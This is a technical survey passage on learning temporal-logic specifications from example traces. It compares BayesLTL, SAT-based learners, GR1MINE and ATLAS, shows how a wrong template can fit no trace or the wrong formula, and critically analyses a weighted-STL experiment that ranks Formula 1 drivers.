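BayesLTL gives a formula a lower prior probability for each extra clause, and a user can raise the prior for preferred templates or propositions. The likelihood is a product with a factor of 0.99 for each trace the formula classifies correctly and 0.01 for each trace it misclassifies. Classifying one more trace correctly therefore multiplies the likelihood by 99, so the prior matters mainly when candidates fit about equally well. BayesLTL searches the formulas with a random walk that adds or removes a clause or jumps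 to a new template, visiting more probable formulas more often.

Kim and colleagues tested BayesLTL on 360 tasks from six planning domains, each with 20 good and 20 bad traces. BayesLTL took 1.2 to 4.7 seconds per task, and its formulas classified 94% to 100% of the traces correctly, depending on the domain. Neider and Gavran's SAT learner timed out on 202 of the tasks with a five-minute limit. When Kim and colleagues swapped a quarter of the traces between the good and bad sets, BayesLTL's formulas still classified more than 90% of the original traces correctly on average. The SAT learner returned nothing when 10% or more of the traces were swapped.

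The seven templates also generated the target formulas, so the experiment could not show what happens when the template is wrong. Even with matching templates, BayesLTL returned an average of 114.5 different formulas per task in the largest instance of one domain, with an average accuracy of 99%.

#### Reading

Each BayesLTL template comes with an English sentence, such as "if a occurs, b eventually follows". An expert has to get each translation right only once, and the user never has to read a nested formula. This probably helps more than the saving in traces, though Kim and colleagues did not test it on readers. The English sentences do not remove the affirmation bias that Siu and colleagues found, so a reader may still miss a condition that a sentence leaves out.

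### When no instance fits

If the template is wrong, it may have no instance that is consistent with the sample. For example, the sketch might be G ?, with {p} followed by {q} forever as the only good trace and {q} forever as the only bad one. The good trace is identical to the bad one from its second step on, so any formula G φ that is true of the good trace is also true of the bad one. No choice of φ separates them, and the SAT check of Lutz and colleagues detects this.

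The same check would have caught a slip in Lutz and colleagues' own introduction. In their example, p is a request, q is the response, and the sketch is G (p → ?). The good trace alternates requests and responses, and the bad one consists only of responses. They suggest X F q for the blank. But the bad trace contains no requests, so G (p → ?) is true of it whatever fills the blank. The engineer would have to add a second clause that forbids responses before a request.

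When no formula fits, a learner without such a check runs until it times out. GR1MINE has no rule for stopping when no GR(1) formula fits, since its outer loop keeps trying larger parts. It returned nothing on 22 of the 60 specifications that were not written in GR(1) form. Kouteili and colleagues attribute these failures to patterns that GR(1) cannot express, but a user can't tell from a timeout whether the formula is large or doesn't exist.

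### When a wrong instance fits

A template is more dangerous when it excludes the intended formula but contains another one that fits the traces. Suppose the robot must deliver each parcel before picking up the next, which is G (p → X (¬p U d)), and the user supplies the template G (a → F b). Given the good trace {p} ; {d} and the bad trace {p} ; ∅, the learner returns G (p → F d) and reports success. Only a trace such as {p} ; {p} ; {d}, labelled bad, reveals the error, because no instance of the template then fits all three labels.

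Some wrong instances fit the sample by coincidence. If each of the 90 instances classified each trace correctly with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the probability that at least one fits every trace would be 94% for five traces, 8% for ten, and less than 0.01% for 20. More data soon rules out these coincidental fits, but it rules out a nearly correct instance, like G (p → F d), only if the sample includes one of the few traces on which that instance and the true rule differ.

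#### Unintended readings of a template

*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ATLAS, describes an analyst studying a program that two processes run at the same time. Each process raises a flag, waits until the other's flag is down, enters a critical section and then lowers its flag. The analyst wants to learn that the two processes are never in the critical section together.

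From one good trace, Neider and Gavran's learner can return "process 0 is at its first line", which is true at the start of every run. The template G ? does not help much, because the learner can then return "process 0 is at its first line infinitely often". This fits the template, but the analyst wanted a condition on each individual moment.

The program can also get stuck with both processes waiting forever. To rule this out, the analyst supplies such a run as a bad trace, together with the template G (a → F b). A learner may then return "whenever process 0 waits, it eventually reaches its first line again". This formula rejects the bad trace, and it holds on normal runs because the program loops, but it doesn't mention the critical section.

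ATLAS lets the analyst add conditions on the formula's syntax tree. For the first problem, the conditions are that nothing under G is temporal and that the formula uses as many of the two critical-section propositions as possible, and ATLAS returns "never both in the critical section". For the second, the condition is that b comes after a in the program text, and ATLAS returns "whenever process 0 waits, it eventually enters the critical section". In both cases the analyst already knew most of the answer, and the traces were needed only to determine how a few named propositions combine.

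Zhang and colleagues also list several solutions instead of one. For a model of a voting machine, they searched for rules of the form G φ with no temporal operator in φ. One rule said that a candidate can be selected only while the voter is in the booth. Another restricted when an election official may be in the booth, and it captured a stronger requirement that formal methods experts had identified for this machine. A learner that stopped at the first formula could have missed the second rule.

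#### Noise tolerance can hide a misfit

Kim and colleagues also applied BayesLTL to 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert had sorted into 16 good and 8 bad. It found ten formulas, each of which classified 23 of the 24 exercises correctly, an accuracy of 0.96. One formula is true when fewer than 25% of friendly aircraft are ever lost and the enemy never shoots at the strike aircraft.

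No formula classified all 24 exercises correctly because the expert's rule combined clauses from different templates, and BayesLTL allows only one template per formula. This became clear only in a discussion with the expert. A learner that accepts only formulas matching every label would have found none, which would have indicated a problem. BayesLTL is designed to tolerate a few errors, so the one misclassified exercise looked like an ordinary labelling mistake.

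A template is safer when used the way Roy and Huang's learner uses a ranking hint, so that the learner tries the template's instances first but keeps other formulas available. However, the search can then become as slow as an unrestricted one.

### Ranking Formula 1 drivers

A template that fixes everything except the weights can still leave out something important. Karagulle and colleagues tested this by learning to rank racing drivers with weighted STL and their exact solver. They wrote a formula for a good race with five clauses joined by ∧:

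- the car completes laps
- it starts near the front
- its lap times stay close to those of the car ahead
- its own laps are fast
- its pit stops are short

The clauses on lap times and on the gap to the car ahead ignore laps slowed by a safety car or a yellow flag. The thresholds are so loose, such as a starting position of at most 20 or a lap time of at most 150 seconds, that the formula works as a score rather than a rule that some drivers break. The learner had to find the weights of the clauses and of the individual laps.

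Karagulle and colleagues trained on the Monza races of 2021, 2022 and 2024 and tested on the 2025 race. They left out 2023 because a false start had shortened it from 53 laps to 51. They corrected lap times for pit stops and for fuel, since a car gets lighter and faster as it burns fuel, and scaled all signals to between 0 and 1. Accuracy is the percentage of driver pairs that the learned score orders correctly.

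The exact solver started from the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and ran for up to four hours. Its objective included a regulariser, a term that depends on the size of the weights, with a factor of 0.2. The baseline repeated the random sampling 1,000 times. Everything was then rerun with a formula that lacked the lap-time clause.

| Formula and method | Training, all cars | 2025, all cars | Training, without retirements | 2025, without retirements |
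|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five clauses, random sampling | 81.2 | 78.8 ± 10.4 | 86.7 | 82.5 ± 2.6 |
| Five clauses, exact solver | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| Four clauses, random sampling | 81.3 | 78.9 ± 10.0 | 86.7 | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Four clauses, exact solver | 90.2 | 64.74 | 93.9 | 81.7 |

With retirements included, the four-clause formula fitted the training races better but did far worse in 2025. Karagulle and colleagues conclude that it overfits, and they suggest a stronger regulariser or a more representative formula. They present the experiment as a proof of concept.

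#### One race is a small test

With 20 cars there are 190 pairs, so the scores of 85.3% and 64.74% correspond to 162 and 123 correct pairs, a difference of 39. The pairs are not independent, and moving just two cars from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes 37 of them. The percentages without retirements match a field of 18 cars, so two cars did not finish or did not start. Misplacing those two alone could explain nearly the whole difference.

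The random samples' accuracy on the 2025 race also varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, although their training accuracies are almost identical. The exact solver's 64.74% is 1.4 standard deviations below the mean for its formula, and its 85.3% is 0.6 standard deviations above. Without retirements, the lap-time clause made no difference to the test result, and the exact solver did slightly worse than the average random sample.

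The learned weights also change depending on whether retirements are included. Without retirements, Karagulle and colleagues rank starting position as the most important clause and completed laps as the least. With retirements, lap times come first and completed laps second. They also report that, with retirements left out, the five-clause formula predicted the 2025 result with over 85% accuracy after only 15 laps. Its accuracy for the complete race was 81.7%, so later laps would have made the prediction worse.

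#### Why did the richer formula fit worse?

The five-clause formula should fit the training races at least as well as the four-clause one. If every car meets the lap-time clause, the learner can make that clause's weights so large, relative to the others, that it never supplies the minimum, and the score is then exactly the four-clause score. Yet with all cars included, the four-clause formula ordered 28 more of the 570 training pairs correctly.

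The four-hour limit could be the reason, because the lap-time clause adds a weight for each of 53 laps. This makes the program larger, so the solver may have stopped further from the best weights. The regulariser could also contribute if it discouraged the weights needed to neutralise the clause. The single test race can't be the reason because it doesn't affect training.

Retired cars are another possible explanation, if their missing laps count as violations of the lap-time clause. No choice of weights can place a car that violates the clause above one that satisfies it, so the clause would constrain the ranking. But the five-clause formula also fitted slightly worse without retirements, 92.9% against 93.9%. A normal lap at Monza takes far less than 150 seconds, so violations are an unlikely explanation there.

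Running the solver again on the five-clause problem, starting from the four-clause weights with the lap-time clause neutralised, would help separate these explanations. If no car violates that clause, the solver would begin at 90.2% and its objective could only improve from there. If the time limit was the cause, the 85.3% on the 2025 race came from an unfinished search, and with more time the five-clause formula might fit the old races as closely as the shorter one did and predict the new race just as badly.
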